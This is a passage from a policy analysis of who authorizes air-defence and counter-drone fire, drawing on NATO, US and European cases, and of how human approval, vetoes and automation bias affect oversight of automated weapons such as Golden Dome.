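2. The same day, the commander of NATO's Air Command raises the alliance's missile-defence posture (its level of readiness) and recommends keeping it there until the threat from Iran subsides.
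3. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the alliance's top military commander, concurs with the recommendation.
4. On 5 March, the Council meets at the level of ambassadors, discusses the higher posture and unanimously supports it.

More people approved each step than the one before, and they had more time to do so. The Council could still have objected to the higher posture, but it was too late to stop the shot. NATO's account of the meeting (NATO, 2026) reports that the ambassadors condemned the attack and that Secretary General Mark Rutte praised the forces involved. It also notes that the Supreme Allied Commander will keep adjusting the alliance's posture "whenever needed", which suggests that the commander does not have to ask the Council each time.

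NATO's accounts differ on who raised the posture. O'Donnell says the air commander raised it and the Supreme Allied Commander agreed to keep it high. According to NATO's general page on missile defence, updated on 6 March, the Supreme Allied Commander ordered the increase. Both accounts could be true if the air commander acted on delegated authority, but it would matter in an inquiry whether the Supreme Allied Commander made the decision or only agreed afterwards. None of the accounts identifies who authorized the interceptor or states how long that person had to decide.

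The interception is good evidence that NATO's prearranged rules can work in under ten minutes. But it was a politically easy case, since Iran had been firing missiles across the region for days and this one was heading for a member country. The Allies would have more reason to disagree if a missile were crossing their airspace on its way to a non-member, or if debris from an interception might kill people in a third country.

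NATO's higher posture also has no fixed end date and stays in place until someone judges that the threat has subsided, whereas Japan's 2023 order was due to expire on 11 June unless someone extended it. NATO's approach avoids a lapse in the middle of a war, but the posture may outlast the reasons for it.

### From air policing to air defence over the Baltic

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania rely on other NATO members' fighters to patrol their airspace, a mission that began on 30 March 2004. Allied leaders agreed at their summit in Ankara in July 2026 to turn this policing mission into an air-defence mission, according to the defence newsletter Großwald (*NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*). Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, called the change one of the summit's key outcomes.

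Under the policing mission, national governments decided case by case whether a pilot could fire. Under the new arrangement, the Supreme Allied Commander holds engagement authority and delegates it to the pilot through the air operations centre at Uedem in Germany. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said there were "no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button", but he was describing the point after someone has identified a threat and ruled out harm to others on the ground or in the air. Countries can still attach their own limits to their own jets.

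These terms come from Baltic leaders' remarks to the press, and the mandate itself may differ in detail. Großwald also reports that no source has given a date for the change to take effect.

The mission had begun to work this way before the summit. In 22 years its pilots had fired only twice, both times in the spring of 2026. A Romanian F-16 shot down a stray drone over Estonia on 19 May, and a French Rafale shot down another over Latvia on 8 June. Latvia's defence minister said that NATO command had made the decision in the second case.

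According to Großwald, the change reflects a judgement that hesitation is now the greater danger, and it removes the minutes of consultation in which earlier intruders came and went. The incident that prompted Estonia to push for the change only partly supports this. In September 2025 Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. If three officials had to approve a shot in turn and took two minutes each on average, all three would have answered within 12 minutes 94% of the time. A government would probably have had time to decide, and may have judged that shooting down a crewed Russian jet was a bad idea.

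Rutte made a similar point in October 2025, after several Russian incursions. He rejected calls to shoot down every Russian plane that enters allied airspace, saying pilots should guide out those that pose no threat. The new arrangement should help more against drones and missiles, because the harm from a late decision is clearer and a mistaken shot is less likely to start a war.

### National caveats

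National caveats are the limits that a government places on its own forces in a NATO mission. Tidey's *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* gives several examples. One country may let its pilots fire based on radar readings, while another requires them to see the target first. Some governments limit the weapons their jets carry, and in Afghanistan some restricted where their troops could go. A common caveat requires the senior national officer to get permission from home before joining a new operation.

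These caveats have very different effects on a shot. Suppose a fighter is 40 km from a drone and flies toward it at 250 metres per second. If the pilot has to come within 1 km to see it, the approach takes about two and a half minutes, and the drone covers nearly 8 km in that time. The pilot might never see a cruise missile that is flying away at the fighter's speed. But a visual check also provides separate evidence and could catch a mistake that everyone watching the radar shares.

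A call to the home capital also delays the shot. If the answer takes five minutes, the same drone flies another 15 km. The call makes the shot safer only if the officials at home know something that the controllers don't. Otherwise its purpose is political, because it gives a government a veto over its own pilot's actions.

Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, said that more caveats make it harder for the Supreme Allied Commander to respond immediately, and Rutte said the caveats "are holding us back". Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, recommended the Swedish model, in which the pilot or the ship's commander decides. The Dutch minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wanted a single set of rules, partly because pilots flying together need to know what each of them may do. A controller at Uedem needs to know this too, and may have to send a jet that is farther away if the nearest one needs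 permission from home.

There is less evidence that caveats have caused harm than these complaints suggest. NATO officials told Tidey that caveats caused no problem in September 2025, when nearly 20 drones entered Polish airspace and allied jets took off in response. The officials had an interest in saying the response went well, but Rutte, who criticised caveats the same week, also said the allies had responded as they should.

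Governments keep caveats anyway because decisions about citizens "either dying or killing in the name of NATO" are the highest sort of sovereign decision, Rafael Loss of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Tidey. If a French pilot flying under NATO authority brought down an airliner over Vilnius, the victims' families would look for someone to hold responsible. Großwald notes that under the new arrangement, responsibility for such a mistake lies with the alliance's military command, whose Supreme Allied Commander voters can't remove, and not with a national government.

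The reply to this objection is that governments still control the conditions for firing, even though they no longer control each shot. They agreed to the Baltic change, they can still attach caveats, and they decide whether to send jets. This answers the objection if governments know in some detail what they have agreed to and revisit it when circumstances change. It is less convincing for a broad permission without an end date, because the government then has no set time to reconsider it.

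At their Riga summit in 2006, NATO allies discussed cutting back caveats, but little changed. In 2025 Loss thought the chances of reducing them were better for air defence on the eastern flank, but called the idea that they might soon disappear "far-fetched". Governments could instead narrow them. A country could, for example, stop requiring its forces to seek approval from home before engaging uncrewed objects below a certain speed and height, but keep the requirement for anything that might have a pilot.

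Even a country that can shoot down an intruder by itself has a reason to agree on the rules with its allies first. Loss pointed out that if a country acts alone and other members disapprove, the shootdown can divide the alliance.

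## Drones over bases and borders: what happened where nobody could authorize fire

Japan and NATO could give permission in advance because officials had written down who may fire, and at what. For years, the equivalent rules for American bases at home were missing, contradictory or hard to apply. The drones that exposed these problems were slow, and officials often had days to decide what to do about them.

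### Seventeen nights over Langley

Drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023, according to CBS News' *Drone swarms inside the U.S. could be spying*. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected them but could not establish their intent, and that no one had the authority to act. Rob Wittman, the area's congressman, told a House hearing that base officials had not received authority to respond, according to The War Zone's *OK To Shoot Down Cartel Drones Flying Over Border Sought*.

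A committee of any size had time to meet every morning between the first night and the last to decide what to do, but no clear rule covered a drone that only watched. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), every American base keeps the right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Guards could therefore have fired at a drone that dived at a parked fighter, but this right gave them no grounds to fire at one that circled and left.

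The flights killed nobody, so the harm they did is hard to estimate. It lies in whatever the operators learned about the base and in their showing that they could return night after night. Rear Admiral Paul Spedero of the Joint Staff told Congress in April 2025 that the military would not be prepared to defend the homeland adequately against drones, Defense One (2025) reported. Glen VanHerck, a retired general who had commanded the defence of North America, blamed a lack of policies and laws. A senior official in the Biden White House played down the intrusion.

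Bloomberg Government's *More Power to Shoot Down Drones Over Bases Urged by US General* (2025) reports that General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, counted 350 drone detections at 100 installations in 2024. Only about half of bases had the authority to shoot drones down, and Guillot wanted Congress to extend it to all of them.

### Tower 22 and al-Tanf

The attack on Tower 22, the American outpost in Jordan, looks at first like a case of mistaken identity. Gopalaswamy and Dant treat it as one, and early military assessments had suggested that the crew might have taken the drone for a returning friendly aircraft. The Army's final investigation found a different cause. The Washington Post obtained a heavily redacted copy, and its account, republished by Stars and Stripes (2025), gives these local times for 28 January 2024:

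- **Shortly after 04:00:** the outpost receives a report that militias have discussed a drone attack online. The second-in-command tells the watch team to "stay vigilant".
- **05:30:** the team watches a friendly drone finish its flight.
- **05:31:** the screen shows an unknown object approaching from the south. The team and its best camera stay on the friendly drone.
- **05:35:** the attack drone hits the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens.

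Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members recalled only objects they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. Nobody labelled the drone friendly or was kept waiting after asking for permission to fire.

Authority still played a part. An enlisted leader ran the night shift instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". But four minutes was a long time in air defence. If each person took 30 seconds on average to answer, three people asked in turn would all have replied within four minutes in 99% of cases, and an order to take cover would have been quicker still.

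Permission to fire might not have saved the soldiers, because Tower 22 had no interceptors. Its only counter-drone weapons were electronic systems that disable a drone or disrupt its path. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the militias' Iranian-made drones flew preprogrammed routes by inertial navigation, which jamming does not affect. Unlike the crew, Army Central, the headquarters for the region, had plenty of time when it decided four months earlier to refuse the outpost a better radar and a system that could shoot drones down. It had only one such system to spare, and units in the United States needed it for training.

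When two drones attacked al-Tanf, an American garrison in Syria, on 18 October 2023, the standing procedure required the crew to identify a target visually before firing. That took too long, and the first drone hit the base. The crew then moved faster and destroyed the second.

The brigade that defended al-Tanf and seven other bases later dropped the requirement to see a drone before firing. One soldier had joked that a crew who waited to do so would "see it all the way to the crash". Under the new rule, crews could treat an object as hostile if it flew toward the base at the speed and height of known enemy drones, in airspace where American aircraft were not supposed to be. The brigade commander let junior officers decide whether to fire and gave them extra training. Crews had between 30 seconds and two minutes to detect, identify and engage each drone.

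The brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones by early February 2024. This is only weak evidence that the new rule worked, because the drones usually came one or two at a time and the base with the best radars did best. The militias also exploited a gap in the rule by programming some drones to follow the corridors that American aircraft used for landing, where an unknown object might well be friendly.

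### Why a shot is harder to justify at home

After weeks of attacks, an unknown object flying at a base in Syria was probably hostile, while one over Virginia might well belong to a hobbyist. Let p be the chance that the object is hostile, q the chance that a shot stops it, and L the harm it would otherwise do. Let M be the harm from destroying a harmless aircraft, and D the expected harm from falling debris and missiles that go astray. Firing is then better than holding fire if:

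**p × q × L > (1 − p) × M + D**

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack does 100 units of harm, shooting down a harmless object does 20, and a shot has an 80% chance of stopping an attack. Over a desert, where firing might itself do 1 unit of harm, it makes sense to fire once the chance that the object is hostile exceeds 21%. Over a town, where firing might do 20 units of harm, the threshold is 40%. If officials have watched hundreds of drones without an attack and put the chance at 1%, holding fire is the better choice in both places. These figures leave out the information a spy drone gathers. Jamming a drone or taking control of it may also do less damage than a missile, which would lower the threshold.

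The formula also helps explain why several agencies want a say. Guards at a base may be the best judges of p, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knows which civil aircraft are nearby, and the Federal Communications Commission is concerned with the radio signals a jammer might disrupt. Each has information the others lack, so consulting them can improve the decision, but only if this is done before the drone arrives.

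### Which American agencies may act

Without a special exemption, an official who stops a drone in the United States may be committing a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) lists laws against wiretapping, interfering with communications and destroying aircraft. Congress has exempted the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and Energy for certain sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA*.

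The Pentagon's exemption is section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets the defence secretary authorize personnel to track, jam, seize or destroy a drone that threatens a "covered" facility. The secretary must coordinate with the FAA before issuing guidance that might affect aviation safety. If the transportation secretary objects that the Pentagon's methods endanger civil aviation, the defence secretary must consult on reducing the danger, but neither duty requires the FAA to approve individual shots.

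The Pentagon had made the exemption hard to use. The DoD Office of Inspector General found more than 20 policies and other documents on the subject, some of which contradicted each other. A site could be covered only if it served one of nine missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence, and nobody had made clear how training bases fitted in. In May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the armed services were still keeping lists of covered sites that did not match.

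A covered site still needed approval to operate its equipment. Officials had to buy and test the equipment and coordinate with the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission before submitting a package of forms. The number of approvals varied widely between services, and a large share of installations had no permission to operate such equipment. At a Navy shipbuilding office in Newport News, the guards were contractors, whom the law did not then allow to use the systems.

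Congress and the Pentagon changed much of this within about a year:

- **August 2025:** the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set up a joint task force, JIATF-401, to speed up counter-drone work.
- **8 December 2025:** Hegseth signed new guidance, described in the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*. (The Pentagon now uses that older name.) Commanders may act beyond the base fence, and unauthorized surveillance of a designated site counts as a threat. The service secretaries decide which sites are covered and may delegate this to their service chiefs.
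- **18 December 2025:** Congress amended section 130i. The Pentagon may now cover other restricted sites that it certifies, one by one, as critical to national defence, and trained contractors may operate the systems. The powers expire at the end of 2030.
- **July 2026:** the Justice and Homeland Security departments issued rules for state and local police, whom Congress had let into the field through the same defence act.
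- **2 October 2026:** a Pentagon memorandum told officials to treat delay as an operational risk.

The December guidance addresses the gap at Langley. A commander at a designated site no longer needs to wait for a drone to do something hostile, because surveillance itself counts as a threat.

The police rules separate slow decisions from fast ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), an approving official signs a plan for each operation, and a prison or power plant may have a standing plan for up to 365 days. An agency that may disable drones must give notice before the operation and notify the FAA within five minutes of activating a system. An airliner on approach at 70 metres per second flies 21 km in five minutes, so its safety has to depend mostly on the planning. By 1 July the FBI's training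 centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies.

The October memorandum covers the approval of equipment, not decisions to fire. According to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), officials who refuse a request must give written reasons. If they have not acted after 30 days, the applicant notifies the office of the secretary, but the request is not automatically approved. Five offices acting in turn, each taking the full 30 days, would still need five months. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reported that a task force spokesperson said the group would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

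### Two laser shots in Texas

In early February 2026 the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, use an anti-drone laser near El Paso without notifying the FAA, according to Fortune (2026). The agency fired at what it believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. The FAA abruptly ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around the city but lifted it within hours, Michigan Public reported. Sources told DW that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without FAA approval.

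About two weeks later, the military fired a laser at a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 km southeast of El Paso. Funk and Toropin (2026), citing lawmakers, reported that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection. The FAA closed more airspace.

The case for a second approver is much stronger at Fort Hancock than at Langley, because the border agency could have recognized its own drone. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate, according to Reuters (2026). In March the FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser together in New Mexico. In November federal agencies signed a memorandum on countering drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

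### The drones over Poland

When about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, Polish law already gave the decision to shoot them down to the Operational Commander of the armed forces, a general, so nobody had to wait for a cabinet vote. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off, an Italian radar plane helped track the drones, and the pilots shot down three or four.

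Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that the first drone had crossed at about 23:30 and the last at about 06:30. On average, one crossed about every 20 minutes, far too slowly to overwhelm officers who approve each target. The cabinet met at 08:00, and Poland then asked its NATO allies for formal consultations. As in the interception over Türkiye six months later, the larger groups discussed the consequences and left decisions to fire to the military.

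Most of the drones were not shot down. The military said it had engaged those that could pose a threat, and many of the others appear to have been unarmed decoys. Holding fire against a decoy can be the right choice, since a missile can cause damage too. A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof that night, and a week later Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister in charge of the security services, said everything pointed to a missile from a Polish aircraft as the cause.

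### Shoot-down laws in four European countries

European laws usually treat aircraft with people aboard differently from drones. The table shows the rules as of late 2025, and governments have kept revising those for drones since.

| Country | Aircraft with people aboard | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Operational Commander, for foreign military aircraft | Operational Commander |
| Romania | Defence minister | A military commander |
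| Germany | Cabinet, for using the armed forces in a national emergency; nobody may order a shot at innocent passengers | Police first, with the armed forces in support |

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked plane shot down, because the state would be treating its passengers as objects. The court did not apply this reasoning to aircraft with nobody aboard. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar power in 2008.

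In 2012 and 2013 the German court held that only the federal government as a whole may send the armed forces into a national emergency of this kind, even when time is short. An earlier law had let the defence minister decide alone in urgent cases. The judges in effect required a group decision on an event that might last minutes. In November 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to let soldiers use weapons against drones when the police could not cope.

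Romania had a drone law in 2025 but lacked the rules for applying it until its Supreme Council of National Defence approved them on 25 September. Twelve days earlier, a Russian drone had spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace while F-16s followed it. The defence minister, Ionuț Moșteanu, said the pilots had permission to fire but decided not to because of the risk to people and property below.

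In September 2025, Lithuania's parliament voted to let the army shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace, after two drones had entered from Belarus in July. Until then, the army could fire only at drones that met a stricter test of danger. When NATO later changed its Baltic mission, it moved authority down through the alliance's own chain of command.

Governments have been slower to delegate the authority to shoot at crewed aircraft, where a mistake is more likely to start a war. In September 2025 Tusk said that Poland would shoot down objects that clearly violated its territory, but would think twice in ambiguous cases, such as Russian fighters flying near a Polish oil platform.

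### Too many approvers, or no rule

No group is known to have missed the chance to fire in these incidents because its members were still voting. Requirements for several approvals caused problems earlier, when American bases needed a series of offices to agree before they could switch on their equipment. Germany's cabinet rule could cause a delay during an attack, but it reflects a deliberate decision by judges about who may use soldiers at home.

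The main problem at Langley was that no rule clearly allowed firing at a drone that only watched. Removing approvers would not have helped, because even a single officer with full control of the weapons would have had no clear grounds to fire. Romania's missing regulations were a milder version of the same problem. Al-Tanf had a rule, but it required evidence that arrived too late.

At Tower 22, the crew's duties were not clearly divided, the night shift was tired, and no available weapon was likely to stop the drone. Nobody got as far as asking for approval to fire. At Fort Hancock, the military had too few approvers, and a call to the border agency might have saved the agency's drone.

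## Firing unless stopped: human vetoes and adjustable automation

When nobody answers, an approval rule blocks the shot and a veto rule lets it go ahead. Silence is common. The coordination centre in Tehran apparently never answered the Tor crew, and aboard the Truman almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

Whether firing by default does less harm than waiting for approval depends on how often the tracks that meet the firing criteria are hostile. In the earlier example of a shot over a desert, a successful attack does 100 units of harm, a shot stops 80% of attacks, and firing itself does 1 unit of harm. Of the 11 tracks that American Patriot units engaged in 2003, nine were hostile. With these values and that rate, firing by default is better only if destroying a friendly aircraft does less than about 354 units of harm, or three and a half times as much as a missile that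 gets through. Eleven cases are too few to establish the rate, but the calculation shows why a commander might choose a veto rule for missiles aimed at a city and an approval rule for missiles aimed at an empty runway.

### The veto window

People who approve a shot have to finish before the launch. People who can veto it have until the interceptor arrives, provided the interceptor still accepts commands in flight. If t_a is the time an abort command needs to take effect, the veto window W is the decision budget B plus the launch delay and the interceptor's flight time, less t_a:

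**W = B + t_l + r_k/v_i − t_a**

With one second for the abort command and the values from the earlier examples, the two windows compare as follows:

| Threat | Time to approve | Time to veto |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 800 m/s | 14 s | 20 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 66 s | 71 s |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range, battery's own radar | 14 s | 36 s |
| Glider at Mach 10, ground radar only | 57 s | 79 s |
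| Intercontinental missile, hit in midcourse | 14 min | 24 min |

The gain is largest when the interceptor has a long flight. These figures assume that the system fires at the last useful moment, which leaves no time for a second attempt. If the ship fires at the slow sea-skimmer as soon as it has classified it, the interceptor hits the missile almost 18 km out, and the crew has only about 22 seconds to object. A programmed delay of 30 seconds gives the crew about 44 seconds, and the interceptor still hits the missile 11 km out, which leaves time to fire a second one if the first misses.

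Aborting in flight wastes the interceptor, and its wreckage falls somewhere. That loss may be acceptable when an interceptor in orbit is chasing a missile whose engines are still burning. Officers have at most 30 seconds to approve the shot, but an interceptor launched at the earliest moment flies for up to 130 seconds. By 30 seconds into that flight, the missile has travelled far enough for its type and course to be much clearer, and officers could use the rest of the flight to call the shot off. But an enemy who learns of the practice can launch cheap rockets to draw interceptors out of orbit, and a defence that needs at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors to stop one solid-fuel missile can't waste many.

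Adding people with a veto causes no delay when nothing is wrong, because the system doesn't wait for them. Suppose three supervisors at the battery facing the 300 km missile each have a veto and take 30 seconds on average to react. One supervisor would react within the 36-second window 70% of the time, and at least one of the three would do so 97% of the time. If the battery needed approval from all three instead, they would all answer within their 14 seconds about 5% of the time. The drawback of adding vetoes, as with suspending a permission, is that some will be mistaken. If each supervisor wrongly stops 2% of good shots, three of them will stop about 6%.

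All this counts how fast people react once they have noticed a mistake, and noticing is the harder part.

### Whether supervisors notice mistakes

Research on long watches began with wartime radar operators. In Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened about 24 times an hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Mistaken shots by an automatic battery may be much rarer than these double steps, and the crew supervising it may wait months for the first one.

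Automation adds another difficulty, because people stop checking a machine that is usually right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a flight simulator in which they steered and managed fuel while software watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges were very good at catching failures under both conditions. The captain of the Vincennes, who was directing a gun battle while an aircraft approached, was more like the volunteers who had several tasks at once.

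Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to mention an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended a wrong action, the students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

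Stopping a mistaken automatic shot resembles rejecting a wrong recommendation, which these students did about 35% of the time. If three supervisors each had that chance of objecting, independently of one another, at least one would object about 73% of the time. A follow-up experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues' *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), gives a reason to doubt that figure. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer had not announced and to follow its wrong advice.

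In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to air defence. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more.

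Even fairly substantial training may not be enough to keep people from following bad automated advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the other. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and rely on their own expertise, and they did not face the time pressure of an approaching missile.

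None of these experiments used missile crews, and students in a simulator have less at stake, but the results point in the same direction as Patriot's record. Witnesses raised the same concern about newer systems at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

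### Trained supervision and the automatic crew

Hawley concluded from Patriot that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. This follows because the share of mistaken shots a supervisor stops is the chance of reacting in time multiplied by the chance of recognizing the mistake. In the 36-second window, a supervisor who recognizes 35% of mistakes stops about 24% of mistaken shots, and one who recognizes 80% stops about 56%. A supervisor who recognizes no mistakes stops no mistaken shots, however long the window is.

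Training can improve the second factor. In an experiment reported in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), people who had experienced some automation failures during training checked the machine's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures could happen. Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but didn't help them notice events the machine had failed to report. For a supervisor with a veto, following fewer wrong recommendations matters more, because an automatic shot is easy to notice.

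Crews could practise catching the system's mistakes on duty as well as in the classroom. If instructors regularly insert false tracks into a training display, the commander can measure how often the supervisor catches them, and so learn whether the veto is effective before a real airliner is at risk. These drills need to be kept strictly separate from live launchers, because a crew who suspect that every strange track is a test may fail to stop a real mistake.

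Training can't lengthen the window. The Patriot officer whom an Army board blamed for the 2003 F/A-18 loss had only about ten seconds. Against the fast sea-skimmer, a well-trained supervisor who reacts in 30 seconds on average has about an even chance of acting within the 20-second window. It therefore makes sense to rely on a veto where the window lasts a minute or more, and on narrow firing criteria where it is shorter.

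### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum number of approvers or minimum decision time. War on the Rocks notes that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that talk of humans in or on the "loop" misleads people into expecting constant oversight of each shot.

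The directive requires a quorum to approve autonomous weapons, but not individual shots. Before formal development of a weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and all three must approve again. Any one of them can block the weapon, and they have months to decide.

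Air and missile defences are mostly exempt from this review, under an exception for supervised weapons that answer time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive calls these weapons "operator-supervised", meaning that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator who stops a gun after its tenth burst at a stream of drones may satisfy that wording. But if the target is an airliner, the first interceptor does the unacceptable damage, so the operator can prevent it only during the veto window.

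The definitions also affect group approvals, which could help officers through a drone raid. An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", but not a general class of targets. The weapon can stay in the semi-autonomous category if officers approve a cluster of eight drones on the screen, but if they approve everything flying low and slow for the next 20 minutes, it is firing autonomously and needs supervision.

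Several provisions address mistakes like those of 2003. Displays must clearly show the system's status and which actions the operator and the system each perform. Under that standard, a director who ordered the launchers readied would have seen that the batteries were in automatic mode. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get the operator's input.

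In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review, which weakens it by replacing three signatures with one. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for keeping waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reason and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The reports inform people outside the Pentagon after the fact, but a waiver still needs only one signature.

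The President's deadline for revising the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy passed in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and yearly reviews are to follow, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked what would offset the risks of any revision that shortens testing or curtails human judgment (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards and reviews risk "friendly fire and civilian harm", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

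The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write the review process into law and require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. A central store of data on failures and near misses would be especially useful, given how long Patriot's testers dismissed its classification errors. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang's account of the Senate text mentions no rule on who may raise a system's level of automation, the decision that Golden Dome makes more important.

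### Golden Dome's dial

Golden Dome is meant to combine Patriot, THAAD, Aegis, new sensors and possibly interceptors in orbit into a single defence of the United States. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told a symposium in Alabama on 11 August 2026 that users should be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He expects crews to move toward full automation as a fight speeds up. AI would combine the sensor data, pick a weapon for each threat and assess the result.

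Adjustable automation makes sense because a setting that suits a raid of hundreds of missiles is wrong for a quiet night with one unidentified aircraft off Virginia. But "the warfighter", Guetlein's word for the person who chooses the setting, could mean a battery operator, a general or the President.

A single automation setting would also be a poor fit for the whole system. In the boost phase, when at most 30 seconds remain for a decision, the setting "none" means that the interceptors don't fire. Full automation is most dangerous in the low layer, which protects American cities from cruise missiles and drones in the same air that airliners use. Guetlein wants no seams between the systems, and a shared air picture would help every layer and might have saved the Tornado. But each layer needs its own automation setting, because with a shared one, a decision about warheads in space could change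 what a Patriot does near an airport.

It is unclear whether a fully automatic Golden Dome would need the directive's senior review. The exemption covers "local defense", and a shield over a continent is hard to call local. But the exemption also includes networked defence of installations by weapons located elsewhere, which could be stretched to cover interceptors in orbit. The directive requires the Pentagon to document a determination that the exemption applies. CSIS argues that the whole chain from sensor to shooter should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the software that ranks threats and picks weapons under the same review as the interceptors.

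There is still time to settle this. The first large tests checked command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). By August the orbital interceptors had passed only the first of four stages in a design competition, and the Space Force wants to show by 2028 that they can work with the rest of the system.

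### A quorum on the setting

A quorum that is far too slow to approve a single shot can be fast enough to change the automation setting, and one such decision covers the whole raid. Suppose three of five officers must agree to turn automation up, they need 20 seconds to convene, and each then takes 30 seconds on average to answer. They will almost certainly finish within two minutes. With satellite warning, that is before a ballistic missile from 1,000 km away arrives, and well before an intercontinental warhead does. It is too late for boost-phase interception, because the launch itself is the first warning, so the group has to choose that layer's setting days or weeks ahead.

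Raising the level of automation needs the quorum but, as with other permissions, any one member could lower it to human approval, because people can then still fire. Switching a layer off entirely should also need the quorum, since one mistaken, bribed or frightened official could otherwise leave the country open during an attack. In the boost phase, going back to approval is nearly the same as switching the layer off, so a single member's order to return to approval could lapse after a few minutes unless the others confirm it.

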